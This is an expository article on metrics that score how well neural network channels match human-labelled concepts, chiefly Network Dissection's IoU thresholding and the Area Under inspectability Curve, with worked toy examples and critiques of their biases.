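# Metrics for how well neural network channels match human concepts, and whether one score can compare networks

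## What it means for a channel to match a concept

Concept alignment metrics measure how closely a neural network's internal responses agree with concepts that people can name, such as "wheel" or "grass". Most of them treat a channel, one of the many parallel outputs of a layer, as a detector and compare its responses with labels that people have drawn on images. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) scored the channels of image networks this way, and *Semantic Bottlenecks* (Losch, Fritz and Schiele, 2021) condensed such scores into one number per layer, the Area Under inspectability Curve (AUiC). If these scores are sound, they could be used to rank networks by how easily people can interpret their internal responses.

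### Layers, channels and activation maps

A network is given a photograph of a street with a parked car, a pedestrian and some buildings, and must assign every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. It works in steps called layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. In a convolutional network, a common type for images, a layer outputs a stack of grids laid over the photograph, one per channel. A channel applies the same small set of weights at every position. Its grid, called the activation map, has high values where the image content fits those weights and low values elsewhere. The grid is usually coarser than the photograph, so each cell covers a block of pixels.

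Losch and colleagues studied this task on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes in which every pixel is labeled with one of 19 classes. One of their networks, PSPNet, has 1,024 channels in a middle layer and 4,096 in a late one. To find out what the network has detected by the middle layer, someone could look at each channel's map. If a channel fires only on wheels, its map shows where the network has detected wheels in any photograph. Bau and colleagues found a channel in an object classifier that detects bicycle wheels. Being able to read channels this way would be useful for a self-driving car. Losch and colleagues conjecture that readable layers at several depths could help catch failures when one layer indicates a concept that conflicts with another layer's.

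### One concept, several concepts, many channels

Whether channels lend themselves to this kind of reading is another matter. Suppose that annotators label a tiny street picture of four rows and six columns:

```
sky        sky    sky    sky        sky        sky
building   car    car    building   building   head
car        car    car    car        building   torso
wheel      road   road   wheel      road       leg
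```

The two "wheel" cells form the concept mask for wheels, which is the set of pixels (here, cells) with that label. The next table gives invented activations for five channels of one layer. Every cell with the same label has the same value to keep the arithmetic short.

| Label | Cells | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 | Channel 5 | Sum of 3, 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
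| wheel | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| head | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| torso, leg | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| car | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| road | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| sky, building | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Channel 1 fires on wheels alone, and its map reproduces the concept mask.

Channel 2 fires on wheels and on heads. Researchers call such a channel polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. Real channels can respond to odder combinations. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seems to respond to dog noses and metal poles, and maybe boats. But people can disagree about whether concepts are unrelated. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes one neuron that responds to donuts and carrots,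 and another that responds to airplanes and airports, and notes that "aviation" would cover the second pair. Somebody could likewise call channel 2 a detector of round things. So whether a channel counts as polysemantic depends partly on which concepts are available to describe it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses a stricter test, counting a neuron as polysemantic only if intervening on its activations also changes the network's behaviour for both concepts.

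Channels 3, 4 and 5 jointly represent wheels. Each also fires on road, car or person, so none identifies wheels by itself. But their sum reaches 1.5 on wheels and never exceeds 0.5 elsewhere, so a threshold of 1 picks out both wheel cells and no others. This is a distributed representation, a code in which many channels together represent a concept. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to work by Hinton and others in 1986. "Distributed" describes the code for a concept, whereas a single unit can be "polysemantic". The two often occur together. Channel 3, for example, is part of the code for wheels but also responds to road.

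Trained networks seem to contain interpretable neurons, polysemantic neurons and distributed codes all at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) lists the first two as observed phenomena, while noting some scepticism about interpretable neurons. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) gives one proposed reason for polysemantic neurons, which is that a network has a limited number of neurons and often cannot dedicate one to every feature. There is also direct evidence for distributed codes. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) reports that Fong and colleagues found that weighted combinations of channels represented concepts better than single channels did.

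### Units other than channels

If a weighted combination can match a concept, it makes sense to score the combination. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) therefore defines a unit as any scalar function of the network's input, such as a neuron, a channel, a direction in activation space or a feature of a sparse autoencoder.

At every cell of the toy layer, the five channels give five numbers, such as (0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) on a wheel and (0, 0, 0.5, 0, 0) on the road. These numbers define a point in a five-dimensional activation space. A direction in that space assigns a weight to each channel, and its activation is the weighted sum of the five numbers. The direction (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) gives the last column of the table. The direction (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) gives channel 1, and each of the other channels is likewise a direction along one axis.

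One of several ways to find a useful direction is to compute a concept activation vector. As Lee and colleagues describe it, one collects a layer's activations for images with and without the concept, trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups, and takes the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. This method requires examples of the concept in advance.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without them. It is a model trained to rewrite a layer's activation vector h as

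h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_c d_c

where the d's are learned directions shared by all inputs and the z's are the activations of the c features on this particular input. There are far more features than channels, and training forces most of the z's to be zero. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, trained SAEs on vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches. For each of the larger models they obtained 7,680 features, ten times the width of the layer, with at most 38 active on a patch. The values of one feature over all patches again form an activation map, which one can compare with a concept mask just as one would for a channel.

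But an SAE feature may not match a nameable concept. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, found that standard SAEs often split one concept across several features and leave holes in the activation map where it should cover the object.

### Inspectability, accuracy and explanations of a prediction

Losch and colleagues require a single semantic concept to account for the information in each channel of a layer. They define inspectability as the degree to which a layer meets this requirement, so that a person can read it channel by channel. The requirement is strict because a layer can fail it while still containing all the information about a concept. If the toy layer contained only channels 3, 4 and 5, a linear classifier could use them to find wheels without error, but no single channel would represent wheels. Losch and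 colleagues present inspectability as only a step towards interpretability. Colin and colleagues go further and object that Network Dissection treats alignment with listed concepts as if it were interpretability to people. The objection has some force, because a person may find a channel readable even when its concept is missing from the labels.

A network can be accurate without being inspectable. If a layer's activation space is rotated, so that each channel becomes a mixture of the old ones, and the next layer undoes the rotation, the network's outputs stay exactly the same. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of a late layer in AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the number of distinct concepts with a matching channel fell by 80%. Losch and colleagues instead inserted a layer of 70 channels, each trained on one labelled part or material, after the 1,024-channel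 layer of PSPNet, and the network's segmentation score on Cityscapes fell only from 77.6% to 77.4%.

Colin and colleagues tested people's understanding of SAE features directly and found no correlation between a model's interpretability and its performance on any benchmark they examined. With only six models, this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. The rotation, however, shows without any statistics that accuracy does not determine how well single channels align with concepts.

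Inspectability also differs from explaining a single prediction. The usual tool for explaining a prediction is a saliency map, which follows gradients from the output back to the input to estimate how sensitive the answer "car" is to each pixel. Barez and colleagues note that such methods can highlight the influential regions of an image but do not show how the model represents the pixels in its activations. In the street photograph, the saliency map for "car" might highlight the wheels whether the network represents them in one channel or across three hundred.

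### The parts of a score

Every score that compares channels with labels has to settle the same five things:

- The data and labels are a probing dataset, on whose inputs one records the activations, and the concept masks that go with it.
- The threshold turns the graded values of an activation map into a yes or no for each pixel.
- The statistic measures how well these yes-or-no values agree with one concept mask, and the result is the alignment score for that channel and that concept.
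- The assignment decides which concept, if any, a channel counts as matching.
- The summary condenses the results for all channels into one figure for the layer, for example the number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts with at least one matching channel.

Some statistics, such as correlation, work on graded activations and need no threshold. Oikarinen and colleagues compared ways to evaluate a given pair of unit and concept, and they list four choices: the statistic, the source of the labels, the probing dataset and the granularity (whole images, pixels or words). Assignment and summary become important only when evaluating a whole layer, where they can matter as much as the statistic. Bau and colleagues start from the channel and give it the label with the highest score. *CFM* (2026), which introduces a newer vision model and still uses overlap with human-annotated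 segments, starts from the label and keeps the unit that fits it best. In the toy layer, the label "wheel" would then get a perfect score because of channel 1, and the muddle in channels 3, 4 and 5 would not lower it.

### Counting hits and misses

In what follows the channel is the detector and the concept label is the truth. After thresholding, every pixel falls into one of four groups. Here are invented counts for a wheel channel on 10,000 pixels:

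| | Label: wheel | Label: no wheel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel fires | 150 true positives (TP) | 100 false positives (FP) | 250 |
| Channel does not fire | 50 false negatives (FN) | 9,700 true negatives (TN) | 9,750 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of firing pixels that show the concept, TP / (TP + FP) = 150 / 250 = 0.6. Recall is the share of concept pixels on which the channel fires, TP / (TP + FN) = 150 / 200 = 0.75. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the overlap of the two pixel sets by everything that either covers:

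IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN) = 150 / 300 = 0.5

IoU, precision and recall are related by 1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1, so IoU can never exceed the smaller of precision and recall. All three exclude true negatives by design, because a channel that never fired would agree with the labels on 98% of these pixels while finding no wheel.

The base rate is the share of pixels that show the concept, here 200 / 10,000 = 0.02. It determines how well a channel would score by chance. A channel that fired on 250 pixels at random would hit about 5 wheel pixels, for a precision of 0.02 (the base rate) and an IoU of about 0.01. A channel that fired everywhere would have perfect recall, and its precision and IoU would both equal the base rate. For a concept such as "sky", which may fill a third of a photograph, a channel that fired everywhere would reach an IoU of 0.33 without distinguishing sky from anything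 else.

The choice of detector and truth is a convention, and the literature is divided over it. Oikarinen and colleagues mostly use the reverse, in which the concept predicts the activation, and this swaps precision and recall while leaving IoU alone. They illustrate their statistics with a neuron that fires on pets and six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. With the neuron as detector, their example comes out as follows:

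| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A label that is too narrow for the neuron lowers precision and one that is too broad lowers recall. IoU falls in both cases.

In the toy street scene, if a channel counts as firing wherever its value is above zero and the label is "wheel", channel 1 has an IoU of 1. Channel 2 has one false positive, on the head, so its IoU is 2/3. It would be 1 under the label "wheel or head", and Oikarinen and colleagues mention this use of "or" as a popular model of polysemantic units. Channels 3, 4 and 5 have IoUs of 2/5, 1/4 and 2/5. All five channels have perfect recall and differ only in precision, so a middling IoU alone doesn't show whether a channel mixes two concepts or carries part of a distributed code.

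## Network Dissection: scoring a channel as a detector of a labelled concept

In the toy street scene, a channel counted as firing wherever its value was above zero, but trained channels rarely have such a clear threshold. A channel may have small positive values over half of every photograph and large ones only on wheels, so its overlap with the wheel labels depends on the threshold chosen. Network Dissection sets each channel's threshold so that only the top 0.5% of its own activations count as firing.

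### From activations to a detector

Bau and colleagues first run a labelled image collection called Broden through the network. This forward pass is all they need from the network, with no training and no gradients. For each channel k they collect the activations a_k at every position of every map and find the threshold T_k that satisfies

P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005

so that one activation in 200 exceeds it. Because T_k comes from the channel's own distribution, multiplying all its activations by ten changes nothing, and every channel fires about equally often. The rule does need graded activations. If a channel can output only 0 or 1, no such threshold exists unless its share of ones happens to be 0.5%.

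The map is coarser than the labels. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another image classifier, a map has 14 × 14 cells for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, so each cell stands for 256 pixels. Bau and colleagues therefore enlarge the map by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between cell centres with weighted averages of the nearest cells. A pixel counts as firing if its interpolated value reaches T_k. Let M_k(x) be the set of firing pixels in image x, and L_c(x) the set of pixels labelled with concept c. The alignment score is

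IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

where both sums run over images. This differs from averaging the IoU of each image. Suppose a channel covers a 100-pixel wheel perfectly in one photograph and fires on 900 pixels of a second photograph that has no wheel. The average of the two IoUs is 0.5, but the dataset-wide IoU is 100 / 1,000 = 0.1. A channel has to stay quiet where the concept is absent, even in images that nobody would pick to illustrate it.

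Each channel gets one IoU score per concept, so the 256 channels in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer and Broden's 1,197 concepts give about 306,000 scores. Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector of a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If a channel passes for several concepts, they keep only the one with the highest IoU. The layer's score is its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts that remain.

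In their conference talk, Bau and colleagues reported results for an AlexNet trained to classify photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as kitchen and coast. Of the 256 channels, 81 passed as detectors of some object, and together they covered 40 different objects. Two of them detected mountains, with IoUs of 0.13 and 0.11, so they count as one unique detector.

### The Broden images

Broden, short for "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset", contains 63,305 images. Bau and colleagues assembled it from five existing collections and added the colour labels automatically.

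| Category | Average number of images per concept | Concepts | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour | 59,250 | 11 | computed from the pixels |
| material | 1,703 | 32 | OpenSurfaces |
| part | 854 | 234 | Pascal-Part and ADE |
| object | 491 | 584 | Pascal-Context and ADE |
| texture | 140 | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| scene | 38 | 468 | ADE |

The categories add up to 1,376 rather than 1,197, presumably because some words occur in more than one of them. To combine the collections, Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, dropped positional distinctions such as "left" and "top", and excluded 29 overly general synonyms, such as "machine" for a car. They also required at least 10 images per concept. A pixel can carry several labels. For example, a pixel that Pascal-Part assigns to the left front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

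The average colour thus has over 1,500 times as many images as the average scene. For a scene with only a few dozen images, a handful of unusual photographs can change the IoU noticeably. Scene and texture labels also cover the whole image. A channel that recognises kitchens by their stoves will fire only on the stove, so its IoU for "kitchen" will be low even if it identifies kitchens reliably.

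### One channel worked through

An invented dataset has 1,000 images of 10,000 pixels each, and a channel's map has 100 cells per image. Of the channel's 100,000 activations, 500 exceed the threshold. When the map is enlarged to the size of the image, these cover about 50,000 pixels, though interpolation changes the exact number slightly. Annotators labelled objects in 800 images and parts in 500 of those 800. The other 200 images have texture labels. Every pixel in the dataset has a colour name.

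| Label | Images counted | Firing pixels in them | Pixels with the label | Overlap | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car (object) | 800 | 44,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 | 0.19 |
| wheel (part) | 500 | 30,000 | 9,000 | 6,000 | 0.18 |
| chequered (texture) | 200 | 6,000 | 40,000 | 3,000 | 0.07 |
| black (colour) | 1,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 0.03 |

For "car", the union is 44,000 + 80,000 − 20,000 = 104,000 pixels, and 20,000 / 104,000 = 0.19.

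The number of images differs between rows because Bau and colleagues sum only over images that have at least one label from the concept's category. A photograph from the texture collection may show a car, but its objects are unlabelled, so if the sum included it, firing on the car would count as an error. Similarly, a street photograph may show a chequered floor that has no texture label. Including all 1,000 images would lower the IoU for "chequered" from 0.07 to 3,000 / 87,000 = 0.03, below the cut-off, even though the channel would be no worse at finding chequered patterns.

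The channel passes the cut-off for "car", "wheel" and "chequered", but the method labels it only a car detector because that concept scores highest. "Wheel" scores 0.01 lower and is left out of the result, though a person looking at the map might well have chosen it.

Because of the threshold, "black" has the lowest IoU of the four, even though 60% of the firing pixels are black and only 45% of the firing pixels in the object images belong to a car.

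### What a fixed 0.5% does to the score

Suppose a channel fires on a share q of the pixels and a concept covers a share p. Their overlap cannot exceed the smaller of the two sets, and their union cannot be smaller than the larger one. Hence

IoU ≤ min(p, q) / max(p, q)

With q = 0.005 and a concept that covers 10% of the pixels, such as black, the IoU can be at most 0.005 / 0.1 = 0.05. A channel that fired only on black pixels would get this score. The next table gives the maximum IoU for concepts of different sizes, the IoU of a channel that fires at random, and the precision a channel needs to reach the cut-off of 0.04.

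| Share of pixels with the concept | Highest possible IoU | IoU of random firing | Precision needed for an IoU of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.001 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.003 | 8% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 0.004 | 19% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.005 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 81% |
| 20% | 0.025 | 0.005 | impossible |

A concept that covers more than 12.5% or less than 0.02% of the pixels cannot have a detector.

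The restriction to labelled images raises this ceiling for some categories. The 0.5% is an average over the whole dataset, so a channel can fire more often in the subset of images with, say, texture labels. If that subset is a fifth of the dataset, the channel can fire on up to 2.5% of the subset's pixels. The ceiling doesn't rise for colours, because every pixel of every image has a colour name. With eleven names, the average colour covers 9% of pixels, so its best possible IoU is about 0.055, barely above the cut-off.

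Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) defend the tight threshold in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, which presents an extended version of the method. They varied the share of activations counted as firing from 0.25% to 4% for the fifth layer of AlexNet. They found fewer objects below 0.5%, while above it more and more channels received general labels such as colours and textures. In their example, one channel responds to paintings and another to horses at the tight threshold, but "brown" becomes the best label for both at a loose one. They argue that strong activations reveal what a channel specifically responds to, while weaker ones reflect a general sensitivity to brown.

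That is plausible, but the ceiling on IoU would by itself push the labels in the same direction. If a channel fires on 4% of the pixels, a concept that covers 10% can reach an IoU of 0.4, and one that covers 0.5% can reach only 0.125. At the tight threshold, where the channel fires on 0.5% of the pixels, the small concept can reach 1 and the large one only 0.05. Each threshold therefore favours concepts that cover about as much area as the channel fires on, and some of the change from "horse" to "brown" would occur whatever the channel had learned.

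La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, object that the highest activations, those above the threshold, give only a partial view of a channel. They found that lowering the threshold helps some categories of label and hurts others, and that a layer can look uninterpretable at the top 0.5% although its lower activations match concepts well. Their preliminary experiments also suggest that networks use several ranges of activation in their decisions. They instead sort each channel's non-zero activations into clusters, from low to high, and search for the combination of concepts that best fits each cluster. This produces a set of labels per channel, where Network Dissection gives one.

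### Do people agree with the labels?

Bau and colleagues checked their labels against human judgement on an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. For each channel, raters on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk saw 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted. They said whether a given word or phrase described most of the patches.

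They compared the generated labels with phrases that people had written for the same channels in an earlier study. Zhou and colleagues explain that three people had described each channel from its top patches. The most common description became the standard one, or the most confident description if the three disagreed. A channel counted as interpretable if raters confirmed that its standard description was valid. In the main comparison, the raters saw human phrases and generated labels in random order, without knowing which was which. The layers run from conv1, nearest the image, to conv5.

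| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable channels | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Human phrases judged descriptive | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Generated labels judged descriptive | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

At conv5 the generated labels come within 20 percentage points of the human ones, but at conv1 they trail by 45. Bau and colleagues attribute the conv1 gap to Broden's low-level vocabulary, whose colours and textures suit only a minority of the channels there. In their examples, a generated label can differ from the human one without being absurd. People called one conv4 channel a detector of windows, and the method labelled it "chequered". People described another as "horizontal lines", and the method labelled it "crosswalk".

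The averages combine categories with very different results. At conv5, raters accepted 75% of the generated object labels and 90% of the human ones. For textures, they accepted 39% of the generated labels and 96% of the human ones. For scenes, they accepted slightly more of the generated labels (86%) than the human ones (81%), but the scene figures come from only 21 channels.

The percentages cover only channels that people had already found interpretable. At conv5, 71% of 194 channels is about 138 of the layer's 256 channels, or 54%. At conv1, the same calculation gives 21 of 96, or 22%. Anyone who runs the method on a new network does not know in advance which channels to leave out, so these lower figures are closer to how often a label would be both meaningful and right.

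Raters also saw only the patches with the strongest activations. This is a fair test of whether a word fits the part of the channel's behaviour that the 0.5% threshold selects, but it doesn't address La Rosa and colleagues' objection about activations below that threshold. The raters also judged words, not scores, so their judgements don't show whether people find a channel with an IoU of 0.2 easier to interpret than one with an IoU of 0.05.

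### The cut-off of 0.04

Bau and colleagues say that changing the cut-off changes how many channels count as detectors in every network but leaves the order of the networks stable. They observed this in the networks they tested, and it may not hold for others. If one network had 50 channels that each matched a different concept with an IoU of 0.05, and another had 30 that did so with an IoU of 0.15, the first would lead at a cut-off of 0.04 and the second at 0.10.

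The philosopher Timo Freiesleben, in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), calls the 0.04 threshold surprisingly low and notes that it comes without an explanation. Even the best examples in the 2017 paper reach only about 0.3. He adds that in ResNet, the network with the most unique detectors, only a small fraction of the channels reach even 0.04, that only about a quarter of Broden's concepts have a matching channel, and that as many as 37 channels share the label "airplane".

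The claim that few channels pass does not fit the published counts. Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, counted the object detectors in the last convolutional layer of four networks:

| Network | Trained on | Object detectors | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet (objects) | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places (scenes) | 81 | 40 |
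| ResNet | ImageNet (objects) | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places (scenes) | 774 | 84 |

That layer of ResNet-152 has 2,048 channels, so about two in five pass as object detectors, not counting those that detect parts, textures or colours. Freiesleben's claim about the concepts is better supported. The 774 object detectors in the ResNet trained on scenes cover 84 of Broden's 584 objects, or 14%, with an average of nine channels per object.

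Whether a channel with an IoU of 0.04 is a detector in the ordinary sense depends on the size of the concept, as the table of ceilings shows. If the concept covers 0.5% of the pixels, a channel can pass even when 92% of the pixels it fires on show something else, and few people would call that a detector. If the concept covers 10%, a channel needs a precision of 81% to pass. Both channels are far above chance, since random firing never exceeds an IoU of 0.005. But real activation maps are not random scatter, and a channel's best score out of 1,197 will be higher than its typical one. Random mixtures of AlexNet's channels yielded a fifth as many unique detectors as the channels themselves, so passing the cut-off is not by itself a sign that the network has a channel dedicated to the concept.

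A channel with a low IoU can still be good at a different task. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, describe a channel in a VGG-16 scene classifier that matches airplanes with an IoU of only 0.09. They then used the channel's highest activation in each image to decide whether the image showed an airplane. On ImageNet photographs, which the network was not trained on, this rule reached a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing gives 50%. So the channel often responds when an airplane is present but traces its outline poorly, and the outline is what IoU measures. The segmentation network that supplied the study's labels was trained only to trace outlines, and it reached an average IoU of 0.23 on objects. Compared with that, 0.09 looks respectable and 0.04 still looks weak. The airplane channel is a single selected example,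 so it doesn't show how many channels near the cut-off are equally useful.

The same study doubled the share of activations counted as firing to 1%, which raises the highest possible IoU for a concept covering 10% of the pixels from 0.05 to 0.1. It kept the cut-off at 0.04, so the difficulty of reaching that cut-off changed. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) and *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) both use the original values, the top 0.5% of activations and an IoU above 0.04.

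Even with both values fixed, the choice of what to count can change which network ranks first. Of the two ResNets above, the one trained on ImageNet has more detectors, but the one trained on Places has more unique detectors. Bau and colleagues prefer to count unique detectors, which measures the variety of a layer's concepts but not how well the channels match them. A ResNet channel that matches "train" with an IoU of 0.29 adds as much to the total as a channel with an IoU just above 0.04.

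## The Area Under inspectability Curve

Losch and colleagues designed AUiC so that the quality of each match would count as well as the number of matches. They set three criteria for such a score:

- It should be a single number from 0 to 1, where 0 means that no channel aligns with any concept and 1 means that every channel overlaps perfectly with one.
- It should not depend on the activation function, so that people can compare layers whose outputs have very different distributions.
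- It should not favour a concept because of the area it covers in the images.

Losch and colleagues argue that Network Dissection meets none of the three criteria. They say that even if every channel in a layer passed, this would give "a false sense of security", because each channel needs an IoU of only 0.04. They also argue that IoU penalises small concepts. The top-0.5% rule behind the IoU scores works only with graded activations, though Bau and colleagues had called the scores comparable across networks.

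### From activations to one number

For a channel k, a concept c and a threshold θ, let M and L again be the firing and the labelled pixels, and M′ and L′ the remaining pixels, where the channel is silent and where the label is absent. The alignment score is

mIoU(k, c, θ) = ½ · [ Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L| + Σ|M′ ∩ L′| / Σ|M′ ∪ L′| ]

with all sums running over the whole dataset. The first fraction is the IoU from Network Dissection. The second is the same quantity for the background. (In work on segmentation, "mIoU" usually means the average IoU over all the classes a network predicts, which is a different measure.)

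The threshold is no longer fixed. For every pair of channel and concept, one searches for the value that gives the highest mIoU:

θ*(k, c) = argmax over θ of mIoU(k, c, θ)

Each channel then gets the concept that fits it best at its own best threshold:

c*(k) = argmax over c of mIoU(k, c, θ*(k, c))

Each channel gets at most one concept, though several channels can share the same one. With 729 concepts, a layer of 4,096 channels requires almost three million searches.

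Write m_k for the mIoU that channel k reaches with its best concept. For any cut-off ξ, one can count the share of the K channels with m_k ≥ ξ. Plotted against ξ, this share gives the inspectability curve, and AUiC is twice the area under it between 0.5 and 1:

AUiC = (2/K) · ∫ from 0.5 to 1 of Σ 1[m_k ≥ ξ] dξ

Here 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the factor 2 scales the result to the range 0 to 1.

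The area starts at 0.5 because a channel that never fires can have an mIoU of almost 0.5 for a rare concept. Its IoU with the concept is 0, but it agrees with nearly all of the background. If the concept covers a share p of the pixels, the silent channel's mIoU is (1 − p)/2, or 0.495 for a concept that covers 1%.

The threshold search partly meets the second criterion. Applying a strictly increasing function, such as a sigmoid, to a channel's activations doesn't change the masks that thresholding can produce, so the channel's best mIoU stays the same. The search also removes the limit that a fixed 0.5% cutoff places on scores for large concepts, since a channel can now count as firing on as many pixels as the concept covers.

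Softmax, however, converts the values of all channels at one position into shares that add up to 1, so each channel's output depends on the others. When Losch and colleagues applied softmax to one of their layers before scoring it, AUiC fell to 0.07, a third of its former value. AUiC can be computed with any activation function, but the choice of function can change the result.

### What each channel contributes

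The integral is simpler than it looks. For a single channel, the indicator is 1 from ξ = 0.5 up to ξ = m_k and 0 from there on, so its area is m_k − 0.5, or 0 if m_k is below 0.5. Twice this is 2m_k − 1, and since m_k is the average of two IoUs,

AUiC = (1/K) · Σ max(0, IoU of concept + IoU of background − 1)

AUiC is therefore an ordinary average over channels. Integrating over all cut-offs avoids choosing an arbitrary one, such as the 0.04 that Freiesleben criticised, but the average hides the shape of the curve. A layer scores 0.3 if three in ten channels score 1 and the rest score 0, and also if every channel scores 0.3. These two layers would be quite different for someone trying to interpret individual channels.

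The toy street scene, with its 24 cells and five channels, gives the following contributions:

| Channel | Best concept | IoU of concept | IoU of background | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wheel | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | wheel | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 3 | road | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 4 | car | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 5 | wheel | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

The layer's AUiC is the average of its channels' scores, 0.61. Channels 3, 4 and 5 form a distributed code for wheels, yet channels 3 and 4 score fairly well because they resemble impure detectors of road and car. Channels 2 and 4 each respond to two concepts, but channel 4 scores higher because its main concept covers six cells and its other concept only two.

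A channel that fires independently of a concept contributes nothing, whatever the concept's size, because its two IoUs never sum to more than 1. With firing share q and concept share p, they are pq / (p + q − pq) and (1 − p)(1 − q) / (1 − pq). AUiC does better here than plain IoU, which equals p for a channel that fires everywhere. A real channel can still score slightly above zero by chance, because the method keeps the best result from many thresholds and concepts.

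### Does the background remove the size bias?

Losch and colleagues use the example of a two-pixel label to show why IoU is unfair to small concepts. If a channel fires on one of those pixels and on one pixel outside the label, the IoU is only 1/3. To balance this, they average the concept's IoU with the background's IoU.

In an image of 10,000 pixels, the background IoU for this channel is 9,997 / 9,999, or almost 1. Averaging it with the concept's IoU of 1/3 gives an mIoU of 0.667. AUiC then subtracts 0.5, which is about what the background added, and doubles the rest. This brings the channel's contribution back to 0.333, so the correction doesn't help the small concept.

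It acts on large concepts instead. If E is the number of wrong pixels, false positives and false negatives together, the contribution can be rewritten as

IoU of concept − E / (TN + E)

When the concept is rare, true negatives vastly outnumber errors and the second term vanishes. When the concept is large, the term can eat up most of the IoU. Take a wheel channel and a road channel, each scored on 10,000 pixels:

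| | Wheel channel | Road channel |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels with the concept | 100 | 5,000 |
| Firing pixels | 120 | 6,000 |
| Overlap | 80 | 4,000 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| IoU of concept | 80 / 140 = 0.571 | 4,000 / 7,000 = 0.571 |
| IoU of background | 9,860 / 9,920 = 0.994 | 3,000 / 6,000 = 0.500 |
| mIoU | 0.783 | 0.536 |
| Contribution to AUiC | 0.565 | 0.071 |

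Precision, recall and IoU are identical, but the wheel channel contributes eight times as much.

The base rates partly justify this. A channel that fired everywhere would have an IoU of 0.01 for wheels and 0.50 for road, so 0.571 is far above that baseline for the wheel channel but only slightly above it for the road channel. The wheel channel fires on 0.4% of the pixels without a wheel, while the road channel fires on 40% of the pixels without road, so most people would call the wheel channel the better detector.

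An eightfold gap is harder to justify, because the road channel gets 70% of the pixels right, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If a concept covers half the pixels and a channel makes false positives and false negatives equally often, the channel's contribution reaches zero once a third of all pixels are wrong, although it still carries information about the concept until half of them are. The penalty grows with the share of pixels that the concept covers. If precision and recall are both 2/3, the IoU is always 0.5, but the contribution is 0.49 for a concept that covers 1% of the pixels, 0.43 at 10%, 0.25 at 30% and 0 at 50%.

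So AUiC is biased against large concepts when channels have equal precision and recall, but that may be the wrong comparison. Activation maps are coarse, and Zhou and colleagues note that the enlarged maps may be a few pixels out of place. These errors fall along an object's edges, and small objects have more edge for their area. Suppose a channel fires on a square object and a one-pixel border around it, in an image of 10,000 pixels. The channel contributes 0.69 if the object is 10 × 10 pixels and 0.89 if it is 70 × 70. With the same blur, the small concept still scores lower, as it did under IoU.

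The third criterion therefore has no definite meaning until one decides which errors are equally bad for concepts of different sizes. Including the background in the average does remove the credit that almost any channel gets when a concept is large.

### Tests on layers with known answers

Losch and colleagues built two types of semantic bottleneck and compared AUiC with Network Dissection on them. Semantic bottlenecks, introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output* (2019), are narrow layers inserted into a trained network so that all later computation must pass through them.

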